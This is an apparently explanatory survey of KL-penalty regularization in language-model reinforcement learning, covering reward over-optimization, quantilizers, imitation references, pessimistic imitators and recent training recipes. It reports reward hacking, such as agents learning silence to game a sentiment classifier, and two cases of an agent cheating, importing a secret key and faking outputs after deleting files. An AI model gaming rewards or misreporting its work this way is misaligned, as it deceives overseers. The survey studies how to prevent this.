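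If the enormous scores come from errors and true value is light-tailed, a policy this close to the reference has almost the same average true value as the reference. Kwa and colleagues call this result catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The name is a little misleading, because a policy that scores very highly but is no better on average than the reference is not necessarily dangerous.

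The theoretical result is more favorable when error and true value are independent and both light-tailed. If there is also no limit on how good a response can be, the optimal policy's true value rises without limit as developers weaken the penalty. This is because optimizing for high proxy reward still favors responses with higher true value, not just those with larger errors.

Kwa and colleagues find the same problem when they keep only responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, as a quantilizer does. If the error is sufficiently heavy-tailed and independent of true value, average true value returns to the reference model's average as the threshold rises. The quantilizer's bound on harm still holds, but in this case making q, the fraction of responses kept, very small weakens the bound without improving average true value.

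To see which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 sequences written by the chat model Llama 7B-chat. The rewards looked roughly bell-shaped, and so light-tailed, for the Pythia model on random tokens and for Starling on the chat model's text. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

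Sampling rarely reaches the tail of a distribution, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling scores highly. The best one scored 2.2, against an average of 0.3 for the chat model's text, but the chat model was extremely unlikely to produce it. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would be about 13 nats from the chat model and would raise average reward by only about 0.02. The exploit in the theorem requires far less divergence for the reward it gains.

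Kwa and colleagues point out that the search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. A light-tailed reward also suggests light-tailed error but doesn't prove it. The theorem shows only that bad policies exist near the reference, and training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL divergence would both grow. They are more worried about training that holds KL divergence at a fixed target, as Ziegler and colleagues' controller did, because after KL divergence reaches the target, the policy can still raise its score by making its rare exploits more extreme.

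The assumption that error is independent of true quality is the weakest part of this favorable result. Gao and colleagues saw true quality fall under optimization, which shouldn't happen if error is light-tailed and independent. Kwa and colleagues suspect that error and quality are linked, because the features that win undeserved reward may also make a response worse. They give a simple case in which optimization fails to improve quality despite light tails. If the reward model's scores are wrong only for mediocre responses, the very highest scores go to overrated mediocre responses.

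Future rewards may have heavier tails. Trading profit does, for example, so an agent rewarded for it would be exposed to the exploit. Developers could clip the reward to a fixed range, but then the agent would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

### Charging more for large ratios

If KL divergence charges too little for large ratios, one reply is to use a measure that charges more. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, propose chi-squared divergence. Their argument puts a number on one of the original reasons for the penalty, that the reward model is most reliable on responses like those in its training data, which usually come from the reference. If its average squared error on the reference's responses is ε², then its average error on the policy's responses is at most about

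√( (1 + χ²) · ε² )

Chi-squared divergence therefore limits how much less accurate the reward model can become as the policy moves away from the reference, while KL divergence gives no comparable limit. Penalizing chi-squared divergence amounts to trusting a high score less when less evidence supports it, which reinforcement-learning theorists call pessimism.

Huang and colleagues keep a KL term alongside the new penalty for technical reasons. The difference shows in how much more likely a response can become at the optimum. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the limits are

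KL penalty alone: π(y)/ρ(y) ≤ exp(R/β)

both penalties: π(y)/ρ(y) ≤ 1 + R/β, up to a constant factor

With R at 1 and β at 0.1, the first limit is about 22,000 and the second about 11. The probability of a one-in-a-million disaster could rise to about 2% under the KL penalty, but only to about 1 in 90,000 under the combined penalty. The combined penalty comes close to imposing the quantilizer's cap, and developers can train a policy with it directly.

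An example from the same work shows what this does when data are scarce. Half the time, the reference gives a decent answer, worth 0.5. It also has two rare answers, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, and gives each with probability 1/(2n), where n is the number of comparisons in the data. The rest of the time it gives a worthless answer. There is a fair chance that neither rare answer appears in the data, so the reward model may rank them in the wrong order.

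When n = 100 and β = 0.1, the optimal policy for the mistaken reward gives the bad rare answer 60% of the time with the KL penalty alone. With both penalties, it gives that answer 3% of the time and the decent answer 93%. Retuning β improves the result with the KL penalty alone, but even at the best setting, around 0.22, the policy gives the decent answer only 83% of the time, because a stronger penalty also holds it closer to the reference's worthless answers.

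Under the general theorem, the policy will do nearly as well as any other policy whose responses the reference's data cover adequately, assuming the model can represent the optimal policy. The best β depends on quantities nobody knows in advance. Huang and colleagues also apply the idea to DPO with a one-line change to the loss.

Limiting chi-squared divergence also prevents the low-KL exploit in the heavy-tailed table. From the first row to the second, KL divergence falls, but chi-squared divergence rises from about 100,000 to about 100 million. This protection requires the error to have a finite variance. If the chance of the error exceeding t falls only as 1/t^1.5, the average error is still finite but its variance is not, and the exploit needs only a small chi-squared divergence. A cap on the ratio prevents the exploit in both cases.

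### Comparing where policies lead

All these measures compare what two policies do in the same situation, but over many steps, small differences in action can lead to very different situations. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives an example in which a policy chooses insulin doses for a simulated patient with diabetes, and the proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin than the reference at each step stays close to it in its actions, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

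One proposal is to compare policies by occupancy measure, which is how often each policy reaches each state and takes each action there. The argument for it starts from the fact that people trust a proxy because it correlates with what they want in ordinary behaviour. In ordinary driving, higher average speed goes with shorter journeys, so speed is a sensible proxy for good traffic flow. A policy trained on that proxy learned to block motorway on-ramps, which keeps the main road fast but leaves the cars on the ramps waiting indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever do this, so ordinary driving gave little evidence about whether the correlation would hold when the ramps were blocked.

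Let r be the correlation between proxy and true reward in the states and actions that the reference policy visits. With both gains in standard deviations of the corresponding reward under the reference, and χ² comparing the two occupancy measures, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) · ( proxy gain − √( (1 − r²) · χ² ) )

Suppose r is 0.8 and the policy's chi-squared divergence from the reference is 1. The subtracted term is then 0.6, so a proxy gain of one standard deviation guarantees a true gain of at least half a standard deviation. At a divergence of 100, the proxy gain would have to exceed six standard deviations before the formula guaranteed any improvement. They also show that almost all penalties based on actions alone cannot support a guarantee of this kind.

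Computing an occupancy measure exactly is impractical, so they train a second network to distinguish the policy's states and actions from the reference's and use its output to estimate the ratio. The table gives median true reward over five runs in four of their test environments. Higher is better, but rewards can't be compared between columns.

| Training | Glucose | Pandemic | Traffic | Chat model |
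|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −72.6 | −12.26 | −2.28 | 16.37 |
| Proxy reward, no penalty | −599.0 | −29.57 | −57.38 | 9.16 |
| KL on actions | −73.4 | −12.20 | −1.33 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −74.8 | −12.29 | −1.29 | 16.94 |
| KL on states and actions | −48.9 | −11.73 | −1.25 | n/a |
| Chi-squared on states and actions | −47.6 | −11.17 | −1.15 | n/a |

Every penalty prevented the collapse that came from optimizing the proxy alone. But on the glucose task, penalizing divergence from the reference only in actions did no better than the reference, while penalizing divergence in both states and actions came close to the −43.4 achieved by training on the true reward. Switching from KL to chi-squared made much less difference than including states in the penalty. For the chat model, the gap between the two divergences was 0.13, smaller than the KL runs' standard deviation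 of 0.27. These results are for each method's best penalty strength, as judged by the true reward, and a developer wouldn't have the true reward. Chi-squared has a practical advantage here because it worked over a wider range of strengths.

The chat column has no separate results for states because the two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a chat model that answers a single prompt and has no later states to reach. The penalties differ when a model holds a long conversation or uses tools. Kwa and colleagues note that their result also applies to KL divergence between occupancy measures, so including states in the penalty does not by itself deal with heavy-tailed error.

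### The cost of a strict limit

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that quantilizers, one way of limiting optimization, are unlikely to be cost-effective because they restrict an agent's planning and execution equally whether or not a plan is dangerous. It presents training over short horizons, with an overseer's approval in place of long-run outcomes, as more promising. That method has prevented some multi-step reward hacking in language-model agents, but most other ways of limiting optimization had not been tested in frontier systems when the paper was published.

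The reward lost to a strict cap depends on the task. Suppose the proxy rewards of the reference's responses follow a bell curve. A quantilizer with q at 0.01 gains 2.67 standard deviations on average, while the best policy with the same KL divergence, 4.6 nats, gains 3.03. The cap gives up about 12% of the gain, which seems a small loss for lowering the worst-case probability of the one-in-a-million disaster from 38% to 1 in 10,000.

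Staying close to the reference seems to give much less safety when the useful behaviour is itself rare. If the reference solves a hard problem once in a million attempts, a policy that solves it half the time must make success 500,000 times as likely. A cap loose enough to allow that also allows a one-in-a-million disaster to happen half the time. Changing the divergence doesn't help, because every divergence is computed from the two models' probabilities, and a brilliant response and a disastrous one can have the same probability under the reference. The DeepMind objection is therefore strongest for the tasks where people most want AI to exceed what it could already do.

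Running a quantilizer can also take a lot of computation. A comment in the discussion *Explained simply quantilizers* suggests sampling from a language model that developers consider safe, estimating the threshold with a reward model, and rejecting everything below it. That takes about 100 samples per accepted response when q is 0.01, and about a million when q is one in a million. Best-of-n sampling is simpler and, as shown above, has its own cap. Training a network to behave like a quantilizer without the repeated sampling is harder, and a commenter on Forethought's newsletter calls it an open problem. Someone must also choose q. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), which analyses a related agent, leaves open when such an agent could set its own threshold as it learns.

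### Where the trusted distribution comes from

*Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they act in, compares quantilization to picking an apple from a large heap. If one apple is rotten, a random pick is very likely to be fine, even though nobody has inspected it. The essay then asks, "Where do 'trusted' distributions come from?"

One possible answer is to measure the reference's safety, but that means checking many responses. To be 95% confident that the reference produces a disaster at most once in a million responses, someone must check about three million of its responses and find no disasters. With a cap of 100, we can then be equally confident that the new policy's rate is at most 1 in 10,000. Checking the new policy directly would establish the same bound with only about 30,000 responses.

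The indirect route can still be worthwhile, because evidence about one reference covers every policy developers later derive from it under the cap. It also covers plans that nobody would want to test by carrying them out. But the evidence applies only to the kinds of prompts people tested and the harms the checkers could recognize.

Developers might also trust a reference that acts as careful people do. MIRI suggests weighting each action by how likely a human is to perform it, so that a plan to cut cancer rates by giving patients another fatal disease would count as bizarre. Human behaviour has a long record, including in situations that no test covers. But developers cannot sample from a person millions of times, so in practice the reference has to be a model that has learned to predict what a careful person would do.

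## What if the reference only imitates someone trustworthy?

Keeping a policy close to a base model involves three distributions: the trusted people τ, the reference model ρ that imitates them, and the policy π. Pretraining makes KL(τ || ρ) small because it rewards the model for giving high probability to what people wrote. The KL penalty makes KL(π || ρ) small. Developers want KL(π || τ) to be small, but it can be large even when the other two are small.

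### A coin that never lands heads

Ordinary distances obey the triangle inequality. If two towns are each within 10 km of a third, they are at most 20 km from each other. KL divergence has no such property, as Cohen and colleagues show with a coin. Suppose the trusted coin never lands heads, the reference gives heads a probability of 1%, and the policy copies the reference exactly. Then

KL(τ || ρ) = ln(1/0.99) ≈ 0.01

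KL(π || ρ) = 0

KL(π || τ) = ∞

Better imitation would shrink the first number, but the third stays infinite as long as the reference gives heads any probability. Pretraining does little to remove the last 1%, since removing it would reduce the average prediction loss by only 0.01 nats. But an optimizer rewarded for heads can raise their probability from 1% to 100% with a KL divergence from the reference of ln 100, or 4.6 nats.

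### What a careful imitator cannot rule out

The coin example shows only that the failure is possible. Cohen and colleagues' Theorem 1 gives a reason to expect it even from an ideal imitator. This imitator considers many hypotheses about how its demonstrators choose their actions, updates the weight of each by Bayes' rule, and predicts with the weighted average. The theorem uses an idealized version called Solomonoff induction, which no computer could run. Its hypotheses are all possible computer programs, and a program n bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so simpler explanations start with more weight.

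For any event E that has never happened, each hypothesis about the demonstrators has a twin, a program that behaves identically until E happens and pursues reward from then on. The twin's program is longer because it must also describe E, the reward function and a target score, and contain the code for finding a high-scoring plan. If all this adds Δ bits, the twin starts with at least 2^(−Δ) of the original's weight. The two make the same predictions until E happens, so no amount of data from before E changes the ratio of their weights.

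When E finally happens, the twins together hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight. The imitator therefore gives every action of a reward-seeking policy at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the policy itself gives it, and switching to that policy costs

KL(π || ρ) ≤ Δ · ln 2

If Δ were 20 bits, the switch would cost at most 13.9 nats, even if the demonstrators would never behave that way.

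This bound includes neither the amount of training data nor the time the policy spends pursuing reward. More data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened, and it helps very slowly. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Their proof uses the passage of time, since reaching step one trillion, for example, is unprecedented however long the history before it and takes very few words to describe. A policy can copy the reference until such a moment, adding no KL divergence, and then use its whole KL budget.

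The theorem is alarming only if near-maximal reward requires harmful behaviour, such as seizing control of the reward signal. Cohen and colleagues consider this a plausible assumption for very capable agents. The size of Δ also matters. They describe its fixed part, the code for planning, as small, but even one kilobyte of code would be 8,000 bits, or about 5,500 nats. Developers allow far less than that in practice, so the theorem doesn't establish that a budget of 10 nats is unsafe. It does imply that collecting more human data will hardly ever make an overly loose budget tight enough.

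### The silent teacher

To test whether a real language model leaves similar openings, Cohen and colleagues used the base version of Mixtral-8x7B as the reference in a conversation between a teacher and a student. The agent wrote the teacher's lines and Mixtral wrote the student's. A sentiment classifier scored how positive each student reply was, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. The episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

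They first tried the usual fixed penalty per token. Either the agent found a lucrative strategy and the penalty became too small to matter, or the penalty was so large that the agent never improved. They then built a hard limit into the agent's network that capped the total KL divergence at 10 or 20 nats per episode. This is a stricter control than most developers use.

The agents learned to say nothing. When the teacher is silent, the student tends to be silent too, and the classifier scores an empty reply as neutral, which earns 0.5. Empty replies are also short, so many of them fit into 256 tokens. With a limit of 20 nats, the agent switched from double to single spacing to fit in more. A limit of 10 nats was too tight for that switch, and the agent kept the conversation empty less reliably.

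GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. The table gives the share of comparisons won by the less optimized of the two teachers.

| Comparison | "Better" | "More complex/unpredictable" |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 10-nat agent | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Base model against 20-nat agent | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent against 20-nat agent | 82.3% | 85.7% |

These figures come from three runs at each budget. Cohen and colleagues discarded a fourth 10-nat run because its agent earned much less reward than the others.

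The silent teacher may be further from human behaviour than from the model. An agent that always adopts a behaviour found in one conversation in 22,000 moves about 10 nats from the distribution of those conversations. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that a teacher repeatedly gives no answer to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" in even that share of real conversations. If they are right, the 10-nat agent is within 10 nats of Mixtral but more than 10 nats from the process that produced Mixtral's training text. This is a guess about the data, though, and web text does contain broken transcripts.

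The experiment supports most of the argument. Mixtral left some probability on silence, a simple behaviour that its human sources would rarely show, and the optimizer amplified it. The experiment did not test the claim that policies earning near-maximal reward are simple *because* they maximize reward. In the theorem, "find whatever scores highest" is itself a short program. Silence is simple for unrelated reasons, and it happened to score well with this classifier. When the paper appeared at a conference in 2025, Cohen and colleagues still thought the systems available to them were too weak to show the predicted failure exactly.

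### Why the total matters more than the rate

The silent agents used most of their KL budget in the first few replies. A base model gives an empty reply low probability at first, but after several empty turns it predicts more of them, so staying silent adds almost no KL. The average KL per token then falls as the episode gets longer, although the teacher's behaviour is no closer to normal.

Cohen and colleagues tested this by retraining the agents on episodes of 512 tokens with the same total KL budgets, which halved the average KL per token. If the agents' behavior depended on the KL per token, they should have acted more like Mixtral. The 10-nat agent left the same share of its replies empty as before, and the 20-nat agent left a larger share empty.

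The KL bounds on rare disasters also depend on the total KL over an agent's run. Even an average of 0.02 nats per token adds up to 200 nats over 10,000 tokens, and a limit that loose rules out very little.

*Anchored Decoding* (2026), which aims to reduce the risk that a model reproduces copyrighted text, sets a budget of this kind by keeping the whole sequence within K nats of a safe model. Giving each token an equal share would waste allowance on tokens where the models agree, so the method carries the unused part forward to later tokens, and the total never exceeds K. But an agent that exploits a flawed reward could use the saved allowance to switch behaviour suddenly, so the safety of such a scheme depends on K being small.

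### References that are too confident

Learned references can also fail in the opposite direction. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) trained simulated robots with a KL penalty towards a neural network that imitated an expert. For each situation, the network gave a bell curve over possible movements. The curve's variance was reasonable near the expert's demonstrations. It should have grown away from them, because the network had no data there, but it shrank almost to zero, so the network was most certain in the situations it knew least about.

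If the policy and the reference both have standard deviation σ and their means differ by m, then

KL(π || ρ) = m² / (2σ²)

With m at 0.5, the penalty is 12.5 nats when σ is 0.1 and 1,250 nats when σ is 0.01. The training signal grows just as fast, so the penalty pulls the policy towards the reference's bad guesses and makes training unstable. In one test, Rudner and colleagues fixed the reference's means at a level that earned 60% of the best possible performance and changed only the variance. Smaller variances slowed learning or prevented it.

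They then replaced the network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty rises with distance from its data. On a task where a robot hand opens a door, they gave every reference the same means and varied only how it estimated its uncertainty. Policies trained with the neural estimates succeeded at most 20% of the time and eventually got worse, while those trained with the Gaussian process succeeded nearly 100% of the time. Neither averaging several networks nor setting a minimum variance, which all the neural references already had, solved the problem. The Gaussian process was slower, taking 47 seconds per round of training instead of 12 with 15,000 data points.

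Both groups found that learned references are unreliable in unfamiliar situations, but the remedy depends on whether the reward is trustworthy. Rudner and colleagues could trust their reward because it depended on whether the door opened. In that case, a reference that becomes vague where it lacks data leaves the policy free to explore and find what works. Cohen and colleagues assume a reward that goes wrong when an agent maximizes it. Under that assumption, a vague reference gives the policy freedom in the situations where people are least able to predict what it will do.

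### A reference that asks for help

For that case, Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator, a design from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). It gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis gives it. The imitator ranks its hypotheses by weight and counts one as plausible if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it. With weights of 0.6, 0.3, 0.08 and 0.02 and α at 0.1, only the first two are plausible.

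Suppose those two hypotheses give the following probabilities to three actions.

| | Action A | Action B | Action C | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | – |
| Hypothesis 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | – |
| Pessimistic imitator | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 |

The lowest values sum to 0.8, so the imitator lets the demonstrator decide with the remaining probability of 0.2. It acts alone when the plausible hypotheses agree, and asks more often the more they disagree.

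The guarantee takes one line. Write ν for the pessimistic imitator. If the true demonstrator τ is among the plausible hypotheses, then ν(y) ≤ τ(y) for every action y, so

KL(π || ν) = Σ π(y) · ln( π(y)/ν(y) ) ≥ Σ π(y) · ln( π(y)/τ(y) ) = KL(π || τ)

Any policy within 10 nats of the imitator is therefore within 10 nats of the demonstrator. In the coin example, ν gives heads zero probability as long as "never heads" remains plausible, so a policy that ever produces heads is infinitely far from ν. The reward-seeking twins in Theorem 1 also do no harm, because keeping an extra hypothesis can lower an action's probability under ν but never raise it.

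This removes the error that comes from imitation, but the KL bounds for a safe reference still allow a policy 10 nats from trustworthy people to make their rare disasters common. The guarantee also requires the true demonstrator to stay among the plausible hypotheses. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that this happens with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is the imitator's initial weight on the true hypothesis, so developers must set α well below w without knowing w. Real people may also match none of the hypotheses exactly, a case the theory doesn't cover.

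A smaller α makes the imitator safer but keeps more hypotheses in play, so it asks more often. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that if the demonstrator has |A| possible actions, the cubes of the query probabilities, added up over all time, come to no more than

|A| · (24/w + 12) / α³

Queries must therefore become rare eventually, but the bound is too loose to usefully indicate when. In a toy example, an imitator learns to choose restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency, with about half a million hypotheses and α at 10⁻¹⁴. If the hypotheses start with equal weights, the bound is around 2 × 10⁵⁰. In simulation, the imitator made only about 487 queries in 32,768 steps, and no client quit in any of the 20 runs.

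Language would be harder. If the plausible hypotheses disagreed enough to leave 1% of the probability unassigned at each token, the imitator would have only a 13% chance of finishing a 200-token reply without asking. A policy trained against such a reference must also be allowed to stop and ask, because there may be no complete policy close to the reference.

The largest obstacle is that nobody knows how to compute a good approximation. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models might stand in for the plausible hypotheses, but they hesitate to recommend one where mistakes could be catastrophic, unless a strong argument shows that it covers all the relevant possibilities. The robot experiments also give reason for caution, because averaging several networks did not fully prevent false confidence. If every model in an ensemble makes the same confident mistake, the lowest probability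 is no lower than the rest, and the imitator does not ask for help.

### Using several models

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, describe a method that uses low probabilities in a similar way and that existing models can run. It takes k models, of which at least s are supposed to be safe, though nobody needs to know which ones. The program draws a response from a randomly chosen model and accepts it with probability

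(average of the s lowest probabilities that the models give it) / (average of all k)

If it rejects R responses in a row, it gives no answer. For any set of harmful responses, its chance of producing one is at most R times the average chance for the s safest models.

In a small test, Kalai and colleagues used three sources of images, one of which hid a credit card number in each picture. Picking a source at random would leak a number a third of the time. Consensus sampling leaked no numbers across 30 prompts. It returned no image for 37% of the prompts when R was 1, but returned one for every prompt when R was 4. The researchers deliberately made the hostile source easy to expose by having it give its own image a probability of one.

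The method needs the models' likely answers to overlap, but two harmless language models can word the same answer so differently that each gives the other's version a tiny probability. This problem can grow exponentially with the length of the answer. The method also assumes that the models are independent. An attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in more than k − s models to defeat it, but many jailbreaks already work across models from different developers.

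Penalizing distance from several references protects less than pessimistic imitation. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) shows that a weighted sum of KL penalties acts like a single penalty on distance from the references' weighted geometric mean. If one reference gives a response a probability of one in a million and an equally weighted one gives it 1%, their geometric mean is one in 10,000, before rescaling. That is a hundred times the more cautious model's estimate, which a pessimistic imitator would have kept.

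### Pessimism without an imitator

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) drops the learned reference and has the agent defer directly to one or more trusted mentors, who may be people or AI systems. The real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes a reward could be as low as −L, where L is large. After a long run of good rewards, it therefore sees little to gain and much to lose in trying anything new.

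A mentor takes over whenever the agent's expected reward falls to −1 or below. If L is 1,000 and the agent otherwise expects a reward of 1, a 0.2% chance of being stuck at −1,000 is enough to trigger the handover. Mentors also take control at random times so that the agent can learn from what they do, and these random takeovers become less frequent over time.

In this design, the simple unprecedented events that the optimizer could exploit under Theorem 1 are instead a reason for it to hand control to a mentor. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the optimizer never causes an event before a mentor has, provided that a computer program can recognize the event and that the event is simple enough to describe. They also prove that the number of steps, out of the first T, at which the agent does noticeably worse than its best mentor grows no faster than roughly T^(2/3). A larger L makes the agent more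 cautious but weakens this second guarantee. So far the work is purely theoretical, since no computer could run the agent exactly, and the safety result does not rule out harmful events that take a long description.

### Doing what the demonstrators could not

In the LessWrong discussion of Cohen and colleagues' paper, one commenter objects that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what people can't. One reply is that where past rewards are a good guide to a new situation, past behaviour probably is too. The response is that reward generalizes further than behaviour, since people might reasonably reward a cure for malaria even if it involved steps they would never take themselves. Cohen and colleagues accept part of the original objection and claim only that their approach could lead to "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance".

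Another suggestion from the same discussion is to check whether behaviour looks normal at several scales, from single tokens to a summary of the whole conversation. The summary "The teacher never answers" might look odder than each blank line does on its own, but nobody in the discussion had tested this.

Staying close to a base model may also limit ability less than the objection assumes. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that such models imitate nearly everything people have written rather than one person, and that tools and fast search can extend their abilities further. But imitating so many people makes it harder to say whom the reference imitates. The pessimistic guarantee requires demonstrators whom developers have reason to trust, and the web text used to train a base model doesn't come from such a group. Developers would have to choose trustworthy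 demonstrators and record how they act.

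## Why have recent training recipes dropped the penalty, and what holds the model in place instead?

The guarantees discussed so far all depend on comparing the new policy with a reference, which many recent reinforcement learning recipes no longer do. Their developers dropped the KL penalty mainly so that models could learn faster, and most of its replacements are meant to keep training stable.

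### Who dropped it, and why

Many of these recipes build on GRPO, an algorithm DeepSeek introduced in 2024. It samples a group of responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. GRPO originally included a KL penalty for diverging from the starting model. DAPO, an open recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, dropped the penalty in March 2025 on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point anyway. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) lists GLM-4.5 and OLMo 3 among the large models trained without it.

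DeepSeek itself weakened the penalty when it trained R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, setting the penalty's coefficient β to only 0.001 and replacing the reference model every 400 steps. For its later V3.2 model, it reported that a weak penalty or none sometimes improved results in mathematics.

The Chinese company Z.ai removed the KL penalty "to accelerate RL improvement", according to *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on its model. In *Tmax* (2026), Ivison, Yin and colleagues trained agents with and without a KL penalty. The agents operated a computer through typed commands, often for 20 steps or more, and many runs collapsed after about 300 updates. A small penalty made the collapses less severe but lowered the reward overall, so the final recipe omits the penalty (β = 0).

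Accounts conflict on whether Kimi K2, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was trained with a KL penalty. Lambert reports that the recipes from K2 to K3 have no KL penalty and no reference policy, while Ackermann and colleagues count K2 among the models that kept the penalty. They may disagree only about what counts as a reference. *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* says that Moonshot trained K2 and its predecessor K1.5 by solving a series of KL-penalized problems. Jiaqi (2025), in *Kimi K1.5 Technical Report*, a set of notes on the mathematics of K1.5, describes the reference in each problem as the current version of the model. Such a penalty limits how far the model moves in each round of training but does not hold it near where training began.

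OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the full training objectives of their leading models, so outsiders can't tell whether these companies use a penalty, how strong it is, or which checkpoint serves as the reference.

More generally, Lambert attributes the change to automatic checks of an answer being much less prone to over-optimization than learned reward models. This advantage depends on the quality of the checks. In a later version of their paper, Ivison and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol review the 14,601 tasks they first generated. It judged that 76% had checks too weak to ensure a correct solution and that another 11% leaked the answer. The researchers then repaired most of these tasks.

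In two clear cases, an agent trained without the penalty cheated. In one, it was supposed to break a cipher but imported the secret key instead, called this cheating in its own reasoning, and submitted the solution anyway. In the other, it accidentally deleted the documents it was meant to process, created placeholder files with the same names, and wrote the expected results by hand. Neither attempt earned any credit, and two cases can't show whether a penalty would have prevented the cheating.

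### Limits on each update

Recipes without a frozen reference model usually still limit how far the model moves, but they measure that distance from the policy that generated the latest responses. According to Lambert, drift from this sampling policy now disrupts the training of agents more than drift from the starting model does. One cause is that the software that generates text and the software that updates the weights can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. Another is that a long task may finish after the weights have changed. Ivison and colleagues saw instability grow after 10 turns, but none in pilot runs with fewer than five.

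The remedy is to ignore tokens on which the two programs' probabilities disagree too much. In its reasoning stage, *GLM-5* ignores a token if the probabilities differ by more than a factor of two. Ivison and colleagues use a method called DPPO, which applies a threshold of 0.1 to the absolute difference between the probabilities. A token could rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20 without crossing that threshold, although its probability would be 500 times higher. Total variation distance has the same weakness. It matters less for DPPO, which is meant to keep training numerically stable, because ratios between tiny probabilities are very noisy.

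Limiting each update does not limit the total change. Suppose no update could raise a response's probability by more than 28%, the upper clipping setting that *GLM-5* applies to single tokens. A response that started at one in a million could still pass one in two after 54 updates, and Ivison and colleagues train for 500. The total KL divergence can also exceed the sum of the divergences from each step. For bell curves of equal width, KL divergence grows with the square of the distance between their means, so 100 steps of 0.001 nats in the same direction end 10 nats from the start rather than 0.1.

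A model trained without the penalty doesn't necessarily keep drifting from its starting point. Lambert shows a run of about a million episodes with the penalty coefficient β set to zero, in which the KL divergence from the starting model rose for a while and then fluctuated. But nothing in such a recipe would have stopped it from continuing to rise.

### Resetting the reference

Some developers keep the penalty and periodically replace the reference with the current policy. The formula for the optimal policy shows what this does in theory. Writing ∝ for "equal after rescaling", and assuming that each round of training reaches its optimum,

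after one round: π₁(y) ∝ ρ(y) · exp( r(y)/β )

after two rounds: π₂(y) ∝ π₁(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) ∝ ρ(y) · exp( 2r(y)/β )

after k rounds: πₖ(y) ∝ ρ(y) · exp( r(y)/(β/k) )

So k rounds with a penalty of β lead to the same policy as one round with a penalty of β/k. Take the earlier example, in which the reference flatters 10% of the time and a faulty reward model scores flattery one point higher than honesty. With β at 1, the probability of flattery rises over five rounds from 10% to 23%, 45%, 69%, 86% and 94%, and a single round with β at 0.2 would also raise it to 94%. No round moves the policy more than 0.12 nats from its current reference, and the five movements sum to 0.42 nats, but the final policy is 1.96 nats from the original reference.

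Actual training departs from this result. Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts and, like Gao and colleagues, judged quality with a larger "gold" reward model. If resets only weakened the penalty, lowering β should have worked just as well, but for a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, no fixed β matched the results with resets. The gold model scored its summaries higher than the human-written ones 78% of the time with resets and 62% with a tuned fixed penalty. Resets also helped two of the other three models they tried, by 8 and 16 percentage points, and made almost no difference to the third.

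They attribute the gain to the training that continues after the reward levels off in each round. This moves the model to a flatter region, where small changes in the weights affect the reward less. The proxy reward model was also more accurate on the model's responses there, so the next round started with a more accurate reward signal. The formula can't capture this because it describes only the optimal policy for a fixed reward, not how training gets there. Still, the benefit they measured was in the quality of summaries. Resets remove the fixed anchor, so a safety argument based on closeness to the original model no longer applies.

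### Frozen models as teachers

Several 2026 recipes that do without a frozen anchor use frozen models as teachers. In on-policy distillation, the student model writes a response, a teacher computes the probability of each token, and training reduces KL(student || teacher). *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes the version with several teachers, where each prompt goes to a teacher trained for its domain. *UI-MOPD* (2026) uses the method to train agents for desktop and mobile interfaces. It contrasts this use of KL, which transfers skills, with its older use as a "conservative regularizer".

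A KL penalty towards a reference model competes with the task reward. *Motif 3* (2026) omits that penalty and turns task rewards off during distillation, so the student does best by matching its teacher exactly. *UI-MOPD* keeps a task reward, but removes the teacher's influence on groups of attempts that already succeed well enough.

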